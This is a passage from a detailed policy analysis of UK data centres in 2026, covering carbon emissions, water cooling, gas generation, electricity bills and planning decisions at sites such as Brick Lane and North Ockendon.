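PPAs would have to grow enormously to cover the data centres in DSIT's high scenario. Supplying 88 TWh a year would take the entire output of about 31 wind farms the size of Moray West. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy quoted by Carbon Brief, estimated that data centres could provide a market worth up to £35 billion for 19 GW of renewables. If all of that were wind power averaging 40% of its capacity, it would generate about 67 TWh a year, or three-quarters of what the data centres would use. Solar farms of the same capacity would generate much less. Aurora warned that if renewables and networks do not keep up, carbon-intensive power will probably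 meet the extra demand.

Some operators still buy only a small share of their energy through PPAs. Adam Eaton, chief executive of VIRTUS, which he described as the UK's largest data centre operator, told the Environmental Audit Committee on 1 July that 17% of the company's energy came through a PPA, mostly for wind.

Most green electricity claims compare a year's purchases with a year's use, so a company can buy enough for the year and still fall short at particular times. For example, a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW could contract with a 250 MW wind farm that averages 40% of its capacity, and the two would match exactly over the year. But on a calm evening when the wind farm produces only 5% of its capacity, it would supply 12.5 MW, and other plants would have to provide the remaining 87.5 MW. In Britain those are often gas plants.

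On a windy night the wind farm produces more than the data centre needs. If a gas plant can reduce its output in response, the surplus cuts emissions and makes up for some of the gas burned on calm evenings. As Britain approaches its clean power target, there will be more windy nights with little gas left to replace, so annual matching will become a worse guide to real emissions.

Arka Chanda of CETEx told the same hearing that companies should instead match their purchases to their use hour by hour. Chanda cited a recent paper in *The Electricity Journal* that found hourly matching reduces emissions much more effectively, mainly because it gives companies a reason to invest in batteries. Hourly matching would also cost companies more.

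Chanda also pointed out that a data centre takes one to two years to build, while new generating capacity takes about three. If a 100 MW data centre ran on gas power at a 90% load factor until the new capacity was ready, it would emit about 0.3 Mt a year. That figure is probably too high, because most data centres take years to reach full load.

Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan worried more about total demand than about individual contracts. He told the Environmental Audit Committee that data centres were growing much faster than renewables and would therefore lead to more fossil fuel generation. He said Britain already had to double its electricity supply for electric cars and heat pumps, and he thought it far-fetched that the country could double it again for data centres without fossil fuels. Demand would double again only if developers built most of the projects waiting for a grid connection,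 which is very unlikely. But his argument also applies to smaller growth if wind farms and power lines are late.

The government has made some allowance for this up to 2030. Shanks told an MP in January 2026 that NESO, in its advice on Clean Power 2030, had assumed data centres' electricity demand would quadruple between 2024 and 2030 and still found the target "challenging but achievable" (Parallel Parliament). Four times the 4.5 TWh metered in 2024 is 18 TWh, close to NESO's central forecast for 2030. The target would be at risk if demand grew faster than that, or if the new clean power NESO was counting on were delayed.

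Emissions also depend on where data centres are built. Callum MacIver of the UK Energy Research Centre told a Scottish Parliament committee in September that adding demand quickly was likely to increase fossil fuel use. But putting data centres "in the most sensible places" could reduce the effect, according to UKERC (2026). A data centre near Scottish wind farms, for example, could use power that the grid cannot carry south, but would still need electricity from elsewhere when the wind dropped.

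Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued at the July hearing that Britain's grid is already a reason to build data centres in the country. She said that a data centre in the UK emits 31% less a year than one in Germany, 43% less than one in the United States and 70% less than one in Saudi Arabia. This is a good argument if the alternative is one of those countries. But Dawn Childs, a director of Pure Data Centres Group, had told MPs in June that her customers would rather build in the Nordic countries, where power is much cheaper. Power in Norway and Sweden is also cleaner than in Britain.

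How fast Britain cleans up its grid therefore affects emissions more than how many data centres it builds, at least within DSIT's scenarios. AI capacity in 2035 is just over twice as large in the high scenario as in the low one, while a gas plant emits eight times as much per kilowatt-hour as a grid that emits 50 g per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, the 11.2 GW of data centres in the high scenario would emit 4.4 Mt a year, about 4% of the yearly average that the Seventh Carbon Budget will allow from 2038. If gas supplied a third of the electricity, the same data centres would emit about 12 Mt, or 11%.

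## Evidence on water, gas power and bills, summer 2026

Data centres emit far more if they run on gas, and during the summer MPs asked which developers planned to burn it. The Environmental Audit Committee held hearings on 10 June and 1 July for the inquiry it had opened on the first day of the protests. The protesters had complained about water and fossil fuels in February, and by June campaigners were also talking about electricity bills. They wanted ministers to halt the growth of data centres until companies could prove it would not damage the environment or push up bills, according to *Labour must stop 'rolling out red carpet' for Big Tech* (Johnston, 2026).

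The Environmental Audit Committee does not appear to have published a report or any findings by early December. It has taken testimony from operators, campaigners and researchers, and some of their numbers are wrong. Its chair, Toby Perkins, now also chairs the National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee (2026), which asked on 4 December for evidence on whether the government's draft planning policy deals properly with water stress and energy costs.

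### Two ways to cool a server

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Evaporative cooling does this with water, which absorbs heat as it evaporates. Some sites spray water into outside air before the air reaches the servers, and others run warm water through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates. The operator then has to replace the lost water, usually from the public supply.

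In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates between the servers and a cooling unit outside. Stephen Busette of Siemens, which supplies equipment to data centres, told the Environmental Audit Committee that an operator fills such a system once and then needs no more water. That is true if fans or electric chillers remove the heat from the liquid, but if a cooling tower does, the site still evaporates water. A promise of closed-loop cooling in a planning application is therefore little guide to a site's water use unless the developer also explains how the outdoor unit will remove the heat.

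Dame Dawn Childs runs the operator nLighten and is a director of Pure Data Centres Group. She told the Environmental Audit Committee that Pure had never used adiabatic cooling, a kind of evaporative cooling, and that its new data centres would have no running water.

Fans and chillers need electricity, though. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told the Environmental Audit Committee that a company using less water is probably using more energy. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of this overhead, is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, reported a global average of 1.15, against 1.5 to 1.6 for the industry.

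If a site with 100 MW of computers stopped using evaporative cooling and its PUE rose from 1.1 to 1.2, it would need another 10 MW, or as much electricity over a year as about 32,000 typical homes use. Matt Evans of techUK said the trade-off was shrinking as cooling technology improved and that the industry was broadly moving away from water. He thought water could still make sense where the grid was short of capacity.

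### What 19 million litres a day would take

The largest figure in the argument over water comes from Thames Water, which supplies London and the Thames Valley. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the company estimated between 4 million and 19 million litres a day, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The range is too wide to mean much without the size of the site and its type of cooling, but simple physics gives a rough idea of both.

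Evaporating about 1.5 litres of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. A site that evaporated 19 million litres a day would have to give off about 530 MW of heat day and night, and one that evaporated 4 million litres would have to give off about 110 MW. Sites using these amounts of water would be somewhat smaller, because cooling towers also drain off some water to stop minerals from building up. The upper figure therefore fits a campus of 400 to 500 MW that runs at full load and relies on evaporation all year.

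That is far larger than is typical in Britain today. VIRTUS, which calls itself the UK's largest operator, has about 225 MW across 13 sites. If all 242 data centres in the government's study of electricity meters had relied entirely on evaporation in 2024, they would have used a total of 18 to 19 million litres of water a day. Some proposed campuses are big enough to use that much, but only with evaporative cooling.

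Global Action Plan's own claim, in *Not a drop to drink*, is much more cautious. The charity says a hyperscale campus can need as much water each day as around 10,000 people. At a typical 140 litres each, that is 1.4 million litres, about a third of Thames Water's lower figure. A hyperscale site that relied on evaporative cooling could easily use that much.

### The hottest days of the year

Christina Christopoulou of AWS told the Environmental Audit Committee that the company's British data centres use no cooling water for 97% of the year. They need it only on the hottest days, when the outside air is too warm to cool them. Across Europe, AWS uses 0.04 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the industry's voluntary target for 2030.

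Birtwistle replied that it matters when the 3% falls. At AWS's figure of 0.04 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site running at full capacity would use 35 million litres a year. Spread evenly, that is less than 100,000 litres a day, about as much as 700 people use. If the site used all its water in 11 days, which is 3% of a year, it would need about 3.2 million litres a day, as much as 23,000 people use. Both estimates are rough because they combine a European average with a British pattern of use.

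The result is close to a real request described by the MP Chris Hinchliff, who said water companies had written to him about data centres asking for 35 litres a second, or about 3 million litres a day. He compared this rate to the peak demand of 3,500 homes. A water company has to size its pipes and treatment works for such peaks, so a low annual total does not help it on a hot afternoon when other customers are also using more water.

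Steen Stewart, who advises the government's data centre purchasing scheme, accepted that its sites need water at the worst times. He said the operator, Ark, was investing in rainwater storage. That should help a small site, but the 100 MW site in the example would need to store 35 million litres, or 14 Olympic swimming pools, to cover its 11 days.

AWS also promises to be "water positive" by 2030, returning more water to communities than it uses. It was 53% of the way there, and was working with the Rivers Trust to return 800 million litres to the Kennet and the Thames basin. Birtwistle warned that companies sometimes count water they put back in a different place. Christopoulou said AWS works within the river basins where it operates, which answers part of that objection but does not address timing, because water returned over a year may not be there on the hottest day.

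In most of Britain it would make sense to cool data centres with electricity instead of water on hot days. National electricity demand peaks in winter, and solar farms produce a lot of power in hot, sunny weather. The grid would therefore usually have power to spare when chillers needed more, though a local substation might still be short of capacity. Alejandro Gallego-Schmid of the University of Manchester told the Environmental Audit Committee that south-east England, which has many of the country's data centres, is short of water in summer. He wanted councils to assess water supplies there before approving a site.

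Hinchliff asked whether water companies should cut off data centres before homes in a shortage. Gallego-Schmid personally thought they should, though he said the decision was not his. Busette thought good planning would prevent the choice. The taps in Hinchliff's constituency had already run dry during a short heatwave in May.

Nobody can check how often British data centres add to such a peak, because operators do not have to publish their water use. The witness who cited Thames Water said the lack of data made it hard for the company and the Environment Agency, which regulates water use in England, to predict shortages or work out how much data centres contribute to them. Gallego-Schmid said the European Union already requires medium-sized data centres to report their water efficiency. He wanted Britain to go further and ask operators when they use water and whether it is drinking water,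 rainwater or treated sewage.

### Billions and trillions

Hinchliff also said the country was heading for a deficit of 5 billion litres of water a day. *Water use in AI and Data Centres*, a report by Kenny on the government's website, gives almost the same figure for 2050. Computer Weekly traced the figure to the Environment Agency's collection of water companies' plans. It adds up each area's balance assuming that no company improves its infrastructure. The same plans include reservoirs, leak repairs and other measures meant to close the gap, so the companies do not expect a shortfall of that size.

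A worse problem is that DSIT's estimate of data centre water use in 2035 is 19 to 94 times England's entire public water supply. The department's range is 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year. The public supply is about 14.6 million cubic metres a day, according to PoliticsHome, or 5.3 billion a year. Even DSIT's lower figure would supply about 14,000 sites using 19 million litres a day.

DSIT probably wrote cubic metres where it meant litres. With that change, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.5 trillion litres a year, or about 2% to 9% of England's supply. In DSIT's high scenario for AI, data centres would use about 88 TWh of electricity in 2035. Removing that much heat by evaporation alone would take about 0.13 trillion litres, within the corrected range. The upper end would still be hard to reach through cooling, unless DSIT also counted the water that power stations use.

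This looks like the same kind of mistake that probably made DSIT's first carbon estimate too low, but it makes the water estimate a thousand times too high. Campaigners who quote trillions of cubic metres would be repeating a figure that cannot be right.

### Heat with nowhere to go

A data centre that stops evaporating water must still get rid of its heat. Hayes told the Environmental Audit Committee that about 90% of the energy going into data centres escapes as heat. Childs said her companies' sites were ready to give their heat away, but Britain has few heat networks, which pipe hot water to homes and offices. At a Pure data centre in Brent, in north-west London, the equipment had been unused for years because a nearby housing scheme that would make a network worthwhile had not gone ahead.

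Evans said that heat reuse works best when developers build the homes, the pipes and the data centre together. That is a reason to plan them together where a data centre will be built anyway. Hayes complained that developers were using waste heat to argue for building data centres at all.

At the second hearing, the MP Julia Buckley asked about reports that temperatures around large clusters of data centres were 2 to 9 degrees higher than elsewhere. Slough has more than 40 data centres. Adam Eaton of VIRTUS told the Environmental Audit Committee that his company monitored the heat leaving its own building there but had not surveyed the town. No law requires such a survey. Without measurements, it is unclear whether the reports apply to Slough.

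### Why developers turn to gas

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years but may wait much longer for a grid connection. Evans told MPs that the connection date can also slip after the operator has started building and let space to customers. A developer can avoid the wait by connecting to the gas network and generating electricity in turbines on the site, either until the grid connection arrives or permanently. The industry calls this "behind the meter" generation.

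Hayes cited press reports that more than 100 data centres had asked about gas connections. An enquiry commits a developer to even less than an application to join the grid queue, so this is weak evidence of how many will burn gas. Eaton said on 1 July that only two British data centres had approval for gas generation and that most of his customers preferred the grid, though he thought gas was a good temporary solution for sites facing a long wait.

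A fairly small number of gas-powered sites could produce most of the industry's emissions. Arka Chanda of CETEx told the Environmental Audit Committee that about 30% of data centres might generate some of their own power, mostly from gas. In CETEx's central case of 10 GW of data centres, on-site gas would emit 9.4 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, most of the total for that case. Almost all of that 30%, or 3 GW, would have to run on gas without a break to emit that much, so the figure holds only if developers use gas as a main supply and not a stopgap.

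Hayes repeated the campaigners' February demand for new clean energy near each site, calling it "BYONCE", for "bring your own new clean energy". Chanda told MPs that supplying 20 GW of data centres from onshore wind alone would need 600 hectares, two and a half times the area of Luxembourg. Luxembourg covers about 259,000 hectares, so he must have meant 600,000. A developer who could not get a grid connection would find gas much easier.

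### Campuses in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire

Ministers have agreed to decide the applications for two gas-powered campuses themselves, as nationally significant infrastructure. The first is at Wapseys Wood, a landfill site near Gerrards Cross in Buckinghamshire. The housing ministry, MHCLG, agreed to this for Wapseys Wood on 16 March 2026 (MHCLG, *Data Centre Campus, Wapseys Wood, Buckinghamshire*, 2026).

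The developer's proposal, *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, describes up to three buildings with about 300 MW of computers, air cooling and an "energy centre" on the site. The energy centre would run on gas, according to Computer Weekly's *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status*. The landfill already produces gas, but only enough to generate 7.5 MW.

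Hayes said the developer did not plan to seek a grid connection. If so, the campus would emit about 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year at full capacity. Air cooling would spare the local water supply, but the electricity for the fans would come from the same gas. Hayes added that the developer had not yet submitted its application and might never build the scheme.

The other campus is at Stewartby in Bedfordshire, where Questpit wants to build a 720 MW data centre, according to Bedford Independent's *Bedford data centre designated development of national significance*. At the 1 July hearing, the MP Barry Gardiner said the housing secretary had given permission for a data centre in Bedfordshire that would run entirely on gas and emit 3 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

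The decision of 15 June, in MHCLG's *Data Centre Campus, Ampthill Road, Bedford in Central Bedfordshire* (2026), settled only who would decide on the project, and the housing secretary had not given permission. It allowed Questpit to make a single application for the campus and a gas power station. Gardiner's estimate of the emissions was more reasonable. Generating 720 MW from gas all year would emit about 2.5 million tonnes, and the electricity for cooling could bring that close to 3 million.

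Blake Stephenson, the local MP, was also worried about the land, a county wildlife site with rare birds. A minister could still refuse the scheme.

Clark reports that the government agreed in October that "exceptionally strategic" data centres could use turbines while they wait for a grid connection. The difficulty is making sure they stop once connected, because a developer that has paid for turbines may want to keep running them if gas power costs less than grid electricity.

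### Ireland's experience

Data centres now use 23% of Ireland's electricity. The same share in the UK would be about 75 TWh a year, slightly more than NESO's highest figure for 2050. Most Irish data centres are around Dublin, where the grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped accepting new ones in about 2022 because the local network was full.

Restricting grid connections did not remove the demand for power. Gallego-Schmid told the Environmental Audit Committee that in both Ireland and the United States, natural gas had supplied much of the power for data centres that were built but not yet connected to the grid. If Britain makes developers wait for the grid but lets them connect to the gas network, it may get fewer data centres, each with higher emissions.

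Ireland is an imperfect guide to what will happen in Britain. Birtwistle pointed out that the data centres now being proposed are much larger than those built in Ireland in the 2010s. Britain's electricity system is also far bigger, so one campus would have less effect on national electricity use. The closer British comparison is Slough, where data centres already use 65% of grid electricity.

Childs cited a Pure data centre in Dublin as a good example. It generates its own power separately from the grid and buys biogas, a fuel made from waste or crops. Producers inject the biogas into the gas network and the data centre draws ordinary gas from the network, much as a company with a power purchase agreement draws ordinary electricity. Childs said the site had been carbon neutral the previous year, and agreed when Perkins asked whether MPs might recommend approving gas-powered data centres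 only if they used biogas.

Hayes objected that Britain could produce only about 8 TWh of biomethane (purified biogas) a year, enough for one large data centre. That comparison is about right. Turbines turn roughly half the energy in gas into electricity, so 8 TWh would supply about 460 MW all year. Wapseys Wood would need about two-thirds of that. A biogas rule could work for a few sites, but those sites would take scarce fuel from other users.

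### Backup generators

Nearly every data centre also has generators for power cuts, traditionally diesel. Childs said hers ran only in emergencies. Operators also have to test them, and Evans said environmental permits often require this. When the MP Roz Savage asked how often VIRTUS tested its generators, Eaton did not know.

These tests matter much less for the climate than turbines that run all year, because a generator that runs for an hour a month is on for only about 0.1% of the year. People living nearby still have reason to ask about exhaust fumes, particularly in places like Slough, where dozens of sites have generators. Hayes said residents had contacted Global Action Plan about gas turbines and diesel backup.

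Several operators are replacing diesel with hydrotreated vegetable oil (HVO), a fuel made from used cooking oil and other vegetable oils. Christopoulou said HVO could cut life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions by up to 90%. The reduction depends on where the oil comes from, and engines that burn HVO still produce exhaust.

### Will bills go up?

The MP Sarah Gibson told the Environmental Audit Committee that electricity prices near data centres in the United States had risen by up to about 260% in five years. She was probably quoting wholesale prices at particular points on the American grid, not household bills. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute replied that this would not happen in Britain, because it has a national price. If a data centre in Slough did raise the wholesale price, it would therefore raise it across the country, and households in Cornwall and Caithness would pay too.

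Industry witnesses argued that data centres, as large new customers, could lower bills by sharing the cost of the electricity network. That cost makes up much of what customers pay for electricity, and it stays about the same however much power the network carries. Evans said industrial demand had been falling for years, leaving households to pay more of the network cost.

A simplified example shows when this works. If the network costs £10 billion a year, customers use 300 TWh, and everyone pays the same network charge per unit, a household using 2,700 kilowatt-hours would pay £90 a year towards the network. The example then adds data centres that use 30 TWh.

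| Situation | Network cost | Electricity use | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | £10 billion | 300 TWh | £90 |
| Data centres use spare capacity | £10 billion | 330 TWh | £82 |
| Data centres need new lines | £11.5 billion | 330 TWh | £94 |
| New lines built, but no data centres arrive | £11.5 billion | 300 TWh | £104 |

In this example, households gain as long as the new lines cost less than £1 billion a year. The wholesale price of power can also change. The most expensive power station needed at a given time usually sets the price for all of them, and in Britain that is often a gas plant. More demand means more hours when the market needs gas. If this raised the average price by £2 per megawatt-hour, the household would pay another £5.40. That would cancel most of the £8 saving in the second row, or more than double the £4 increase in the third.

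Chanda expected some upward pressure on prices in the near term, because developers can build data centres faster than energy companies can build power stations and wind farms. He cited modelling for Malaysia in which the use of gas plants rose by 76%, and said this meant gas would set the price 76% more often. That does not follow, because gas plants can run harder in hours when gas already sets the price. In Britain, where gas often sets the price, the effect on prices could be much smaller than the effect on gas use.

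When the MP Sammy Wilson asked who pays for the new lines, Langengen said that data centres pay for some of the upgrades needed to connect them and that all customers share the rest through their bills. Some American companies have promised to cover the shared part as well, according to Chanda, but those promises are voluntary.

The worst outcome in the table is that the lines are built and nobody uses them. Chanda warned of this risk, citing a sevenfold gap between the International Energy Agency's highest and lowest estimates of how much energy the world's data centres will need. Childs made the risk sound larger still when she told MPs that her customers would not build large AI data centres in Britain because power was too expensive, and that most applications in the grid queue were speculative.

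Childs put the extra cost of running a 100 MW site in Britain at £250 million a year, which is too high. Evans had estimated that powering the 50 to 75 GW in the queue would cost about £75 billion a year at 80% load, or roughly £140 to £210 per megawatt-hour. At those prices, the site's whole electricity bill would be less than £190 million a year. But Clark notes that the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

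If Childs is right about her customers, planning the grid around the queue would be a costly mistake. Other forecasters expect much more growth. Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade body, cited projections that data centres could use 12% of Great Britain's electricity by 2050. A campus that runs on its own gas and never connects to the grid would contribute nothing to the network, so households would get none of the saving.

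Where data centres are built also affects bills. Childs said customers pay more than £1 billion a year to manage grid bottlenecks, partly by switching off wind farms on one side of a bottleneck and turning on other power stations elsewhere. Putting data centres near Scottish wind farms would use some of the wasted power, but Chanda said that in NESO's scenarios only about 20% of the data centres expected in Britain could move there.

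The other way to avoid new lines is for data centres to use less grid power when demand is highest. Network companies have to build for the peak, so a site that cuts its demand for those few hours may fit on the existing network. Langengen thought flexible data centres could reduce bills, while one that drew full power all the time would not help much. Wilson asked whether flexibility would simply mean running the backup generators more often. Eaton suggested batteries and fuel cells instead, but said this was "not necessarily practical today".

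## What was decided at the protest sites

Ministers approved the Brick Lane data centre five months after the February protest there. Havering Council had apparently not decided on the far larger campus at North Ockendon by November. The developers at Potters Bar and Iver already had outline permission when people protested, although the Iver permission was under legal challenge. The Scottish events were teach-ins about data centres in general, not protests at a site.

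| Site | Capacity | Land | Planning position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick Lane | About 3 MW | Derelict cold store | Ministers approved it on 29 July 2026 |
| North Ockendon | 600 MW | Green Belt farmland | Consultation closed on 12 April 2026, with no known decision by November |
| Potters Bar | 250 MW | Green Belt fields | Outline permission since early 2025 |
| Woodlands Park, Iver | 90 MW | Green Belt, former landfill | Developer agreed in April 2026 to a binding contract on environmental measures |

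### Four appeals on Brick Lane

The planning minister Matthew Pennycook allowed all four linked appeals by the Truman Brewery's owners, Truman Estates and Zeloof LLP. He acted on behalf of Angela Rayner, who had returned as housing secretary in Andy Burnham's new government. Landmark Chambers, whose barristers represented the developers, sets out what each appeal covered in *Secretary of State allows Truman Brewery redevelopment appeals*.

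| Appeal | Place | What the developers can now do |
|---|---|---|
| A | 47 Grey Eagle Street | Demolish the existing buildings and build a data centre of about 5,200 square metres |
| B | Land east of Brick Lane | Put up five new buildings and refurbish old ones for homes, offices, shops, a supermarket, a microbrewery and events |
| C | Ely's Yard | Build about 4,500 square metres of offices, shops and workspace |
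| D | The Boiler House | Alter and repair a listed building |

The data centre is a small part of the development. *Fifteen Jobs on Brick Lane* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an anonymous blog post that draws heavily on the inquiry documents, reports that Appeal B alone covers roughly 35,000 square metres. It puts the data centre's power at about 3 MW, a quarter of the average for data centres operating in Britain and far below hyperscale.

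Save Brick Lane gives a higher figure, saying the building will use up to 5.2 MW, as much as 15,000 homes, according to Carroll (2026), in *Labour Forces Through London Data Centre Amid Worst Drought in Decades*. The lower figure may cover only the computers and the higher one the whole site, but then cooling would need an unusually large amount of power. The comparison with homes assumes that the data centre runs close to full capacity. A 3 MW site averaging a third of its capacity, as today's data centres do, would use as much electricity as about 3,000 typical homes.

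A data centre this small has little to do with the drought in Carroll's headline. At full capacity and with only evaporative cooling, a 3 MW data centre would evaporate about 108,000 litres of water a day, as much as 770 people use. With another kind of cooling, it might use almost none.

### How Tower Hamlets lost the decision

The council never refused the project permission, because it ran out of time. Carroll mistakenly wrote that Rayner had overturned the council's decision to scrap it, and Eichler (2026) mistakenly reported in *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan* that the council had rejected it.

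The developers applied in August 2024. Tower Hamlets missed the legal deadline for a decision, and in June 2025 the developers appealed to the Planning Inspectorate, which meant the council could no longer decide the applications. On 31 July councillors voted that they would have refused all four. The vote had no legal force, but it gave the council a case to argue at the public inquiry in October. Steve Reed, then the housing secretary, took over the final decision on 23 October, while the inquiry was still sitting.

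Reed's intervention probably affected the date of the decision more than the outcome. The inspector who heard the evidence recommended allowing all four appeals, and would normally have decided them if Reed had not intervened. The council's missed deadline may not have made much difference either, since the developers could have appealed against a refusal and had the case heard by the same inspector.

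The council's planning officers supported everything except the data centre, but its elected councillors opposed the whole scheme. The officers thought the data centre was too big for the site and too blank at street level. According to OnLondon's *Government gives go-ahead to Truman Brewery planning applications*, they said its "modest public benefits" did not outweigh the harm to the townscape and heritage.

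### Why ministers said yes

Pennycook accepted that the data centre would be much taller and bulkier than the cold store it replaces, but thought it would fit reasonably well among nearby buildings. He also gave weight to the state of the site. OnLondon quotes the finding that the cold store was "utterly derelict and home to anti-social and criminal activity".

The scheme would do some harm to the area's historic buildings. Under national policy this counts as "less than substantial", and a decision-maker has to weigh it against the public benefits. Ministers counted jobs, affordable workspace, new homes, community facilities and the reuse of derelict land as benefits, and found that these outweighed the harm in each case.

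That list includes homes, although the protesters' main complaint was the lack of them. The scheme has 44 homes, of which Eichler says 11 would be affordable. Save Brick Lane's figure of six covers only homes for social rent, so the two figures are probably compatible. According to the campaign timeline *Community voices*, the council's masterplan for the brewery, which it drew up with local people in 2023 and 2024, proposed 345 social homes. Tower Hamlets had 28,852 households on its housing waiting list in July 2025.

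Campaigners compared the scheme's 44 homes with the 345 in their alternative, while ministers compared them with the site as it is now, which has none. Planning law favours the ministers' comparison. An inspector judges the developer's scheme and can't normally refuse it just because someone else has a better idea for the land. The main exception is when the local plan reserves the land for another use. Ministers concluded that the proposals complied with the plan as a whole, so the campaigners' alternative had little legal force.

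Lutfur Rahman, the mayor of Tower Hamlets, called the decision "deeply disappointing" and a missed opportunity for social and affordable housing, according to People of Color in Tech's *London Approves Controversial Brick Lane Data Center* (2026). His complaint applies more to the brewery scheme than to the data centre. The 95 homes campaigners wanted on the data centre plot would have housed about one in 300 households on the waiting list.

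Ministers had an environmental statement for the brewery scheme, probably because the wider redevelopment was large. They approved the Iver data centre without one, although its capacity was about 30 times that of the brewery data centre.

### Fifteen jobs

According to the developers' evidence, the data centre would support 15 full-time jobs once running. Appeal B was supposed to create 1,495 jobs, and the offices at Ely's Yard another 260. Save Brick Lane told the inquiry that, by the developers' assessment, local people would get only 95 of 1,520 jobs. Another of the developers' documents had put the number at 305.

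Fifteen jobs in a 3 MW building is five per megawatt, which is high for the data centres now planned in Britain. The Potters Bar campus would have 0.8 jobs per megawatt. In September 2026 Verdant, a think tank aligned with the Green Party, found a capacity-weighted average of 1.2 across 20 planned British sites. Using a higher figure of 1.6 for all planned data centres, it estimated that they would support about 10,400 permanent jobs by 2035, a quarter of the 40,200 that techUK had forecast.

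The government called jobs per megawatt a "deeply misleading" measure, and techUK said Verdant's sample was too small. Verdant is not neutral, since the Greens opposed the Brick Lane scheme. But developers' own figures for Blyth and Potters Bar are lower than Verdant's average, while techUK assumed between eight and nine jobs per megawatt at every new site.

### The plan for North Ockendon

The proposed campus at North Ockendon would have 200 times the capacity of the Brick Lane data centre. Havering Council's cabinet agreed in November 2022 to develop the idea with Digital Reef on a 499-acre site, according to Bdaily's *£5.3bn East London development to create over 2,000 “high quality” local jobs* (2022). Besides the data centres, the plans include an indoor farm, a network to pipe waste heat to other buildings, and a public "ecology park".

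By March 2026 the promised investment had grown from £5.3 billion to £14.7 billion, according to *Have Your Say on Havering's Largest Ever Investment Opportunity* (Williamson, 2026), while the floor space had grown by only about a fifth. The new figure works out at £24.5 million per megawatt, more than two and a half times Ofgem's average, so it probably includes some of the computers. The headline figure for local jobs was more than 2,000 in 2022, but by 2024 the Romford Recorder was reporting 1,240.

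Graham Williamson, then the cabinet member for regeneration, linked the investment to the council's strained finances. He wrote that the council had lobbied the government for more money and received about half of what it needed. This gave Ian Pirie of Havering Friends of the Earth more reason to worry about the council's motives.

The campus would also emit a lot of carbon. TechRadar's *‘This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is’* reported on 11 November that it would not meet net zero and would emit more carbon than any other data centre operating or planned in the UK. The comparison is overstated, because even if gas plants generated all its electricity, a 600 MW site would emit about 2.1 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than the roughly 2.5 million tonnes from the gas-powered campus proposed at Stewartby. TechRadar's ranking may cover only schemes with published estimates.

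### What a Local Development Order changes

For an ordinary planning application, the developer writes the proposal and the council judges it. With a Local Development Order (LDO), the council's planning department drafts the order, which sets out what anyone may build on the site and under what conditions. The department consults the public, and a committee of councillors decides whether to adopt the order. If they do, the developer can build whatever fits the order without applying for planning permission.

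Havering's Strategic Planning Committee handles both orders and large applications, so the same councillors would decide either way. The order changes when the public can influence them. A campus built over eight to ten years would normally need an outline application and then several detailed ones, and residents could comment on each. Under the order, residents comment before it is adopted, and after that only its conditions constrain the developer.

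The Romford Recorder reported that the council said this would give "certainty" about what Digital Reef could build. That helps a developer persuade investors and customers to commit money years ahead. It also helps residents if the conditions are strict, because the developer can't exceed them without new permission. But if councillors miss a problem in 2026, residents may have no formal way to raise it when the fifth building goes up.

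An order also means the council judges its own document. Ray Morgon, then the council's leader, told residents in July 2024 that the council and its planning authority were "two distinct and separate entities", according to Havering Council (2024).

Havering Council later said in *Your questions about the East London Datacentre Campus* that its planning authority had worked in "partnership" with Digital Reef to prepare the order. The authority relied on reports from the developer's side about London's need for the data centre, alternative sites, available power and economic benefits. The council said its planners and their own consultants had checked all this material carefully. Developers also supply most of the evidence for ordinary planning applications, but planners do not help to write those proposals.

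Morgon also said Digital Reef would have to prove "very special circumstances" to build in the Green Belt. Five months later the government introduced the looser grey belt rule that Pennycook used at Iver, so Havering's councillors may not have to apply that test.

An order gives the council more control in one respect. It is the council's own document, so if Havering delays or drops it, Digital Reef cannot appeal as the owners of the Truman Brewery did. The company would have to start again with an ordinary application or ask ministers to treat the campus as nationally significant.

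### Thirty-eight days to respond

Residents had complained in February that 30 days was too short to read more than 2,700 pages. The consultation ran for 38 days, from 6 March to 12 April, according to Havering Council (2026).

Few people would need to read everything, since a resident worried about noise could read just the parts on noise. The council published a plain-language summary, put printed copies in the town hall and Upminster library, and held two public meetings. Much of the length came from a full environmental impact assessment, which campaigners wanted at Iver but did not get.

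The residents' complaint is stronger because the council and Digital Reef had been working on the scheme for more than three years. Data Centre Review (2023) reported that the council had promised an informal consultation at an earlier stage and then abandoned it. Officials met residents in 2024 to discuss whether to explore the idea, but that was no substitute for showing them the draft order. Residents could read the evidence only after the planners had written an order based on it.

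The council's consultation page does not give the number of responses or objections. Planners have to review the comments before the committee votes, and may have to consult again if they make significant changes. In November, seven months after the consultation closed, TechRadar still described the campus as planned.

### After the May election

Reform UK won 39 of the 55 seats on Havering council on 7 May and took control of a London borough for the first time, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Farage says Havering should have choice on being part of Greater London* (2026). Residents' associations ran the council when it developed the data centre plan.

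Andrew Rosindell, the Reform MP for Romford, had visited North Ockendon two months earlier and said the old council "should be ashamed" of how it had treated residents, according to The Havering Daily (2026). It is unclear whether the new councillors agree with him about the site. He does not sit on the council, so he can oppose the scheme without having to replace the money it might bring in.

The new majority could drop the order more easily than it could refuse an ordinary application, because the developer would have no right of appeal. But the financial pressure Williamson described remains, and it may influence councillors more now that they have to set the budget. If they want to adopt the order, they still have to consider the consultation responses and the planning evidence, whatever their party said before the election.

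### Potters Bar after the exhibition

Hertsmere Borough Council had already given the Potters Bar scheme outline permission, so only the details were undecided when Equinix held its exhibition in February. The local group's objections could lead to more planting, lower buildings or better paths, but could not stop the data centre from being built on the fields.

For the same reason as at Iver, the outline permission also limits what climate measures the council can ask for. A promise about the campus's electricity supply is therefore worth much more if it is already in Hertsmere's conditions or in the council's contract with the developer.

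### Whether objections counted

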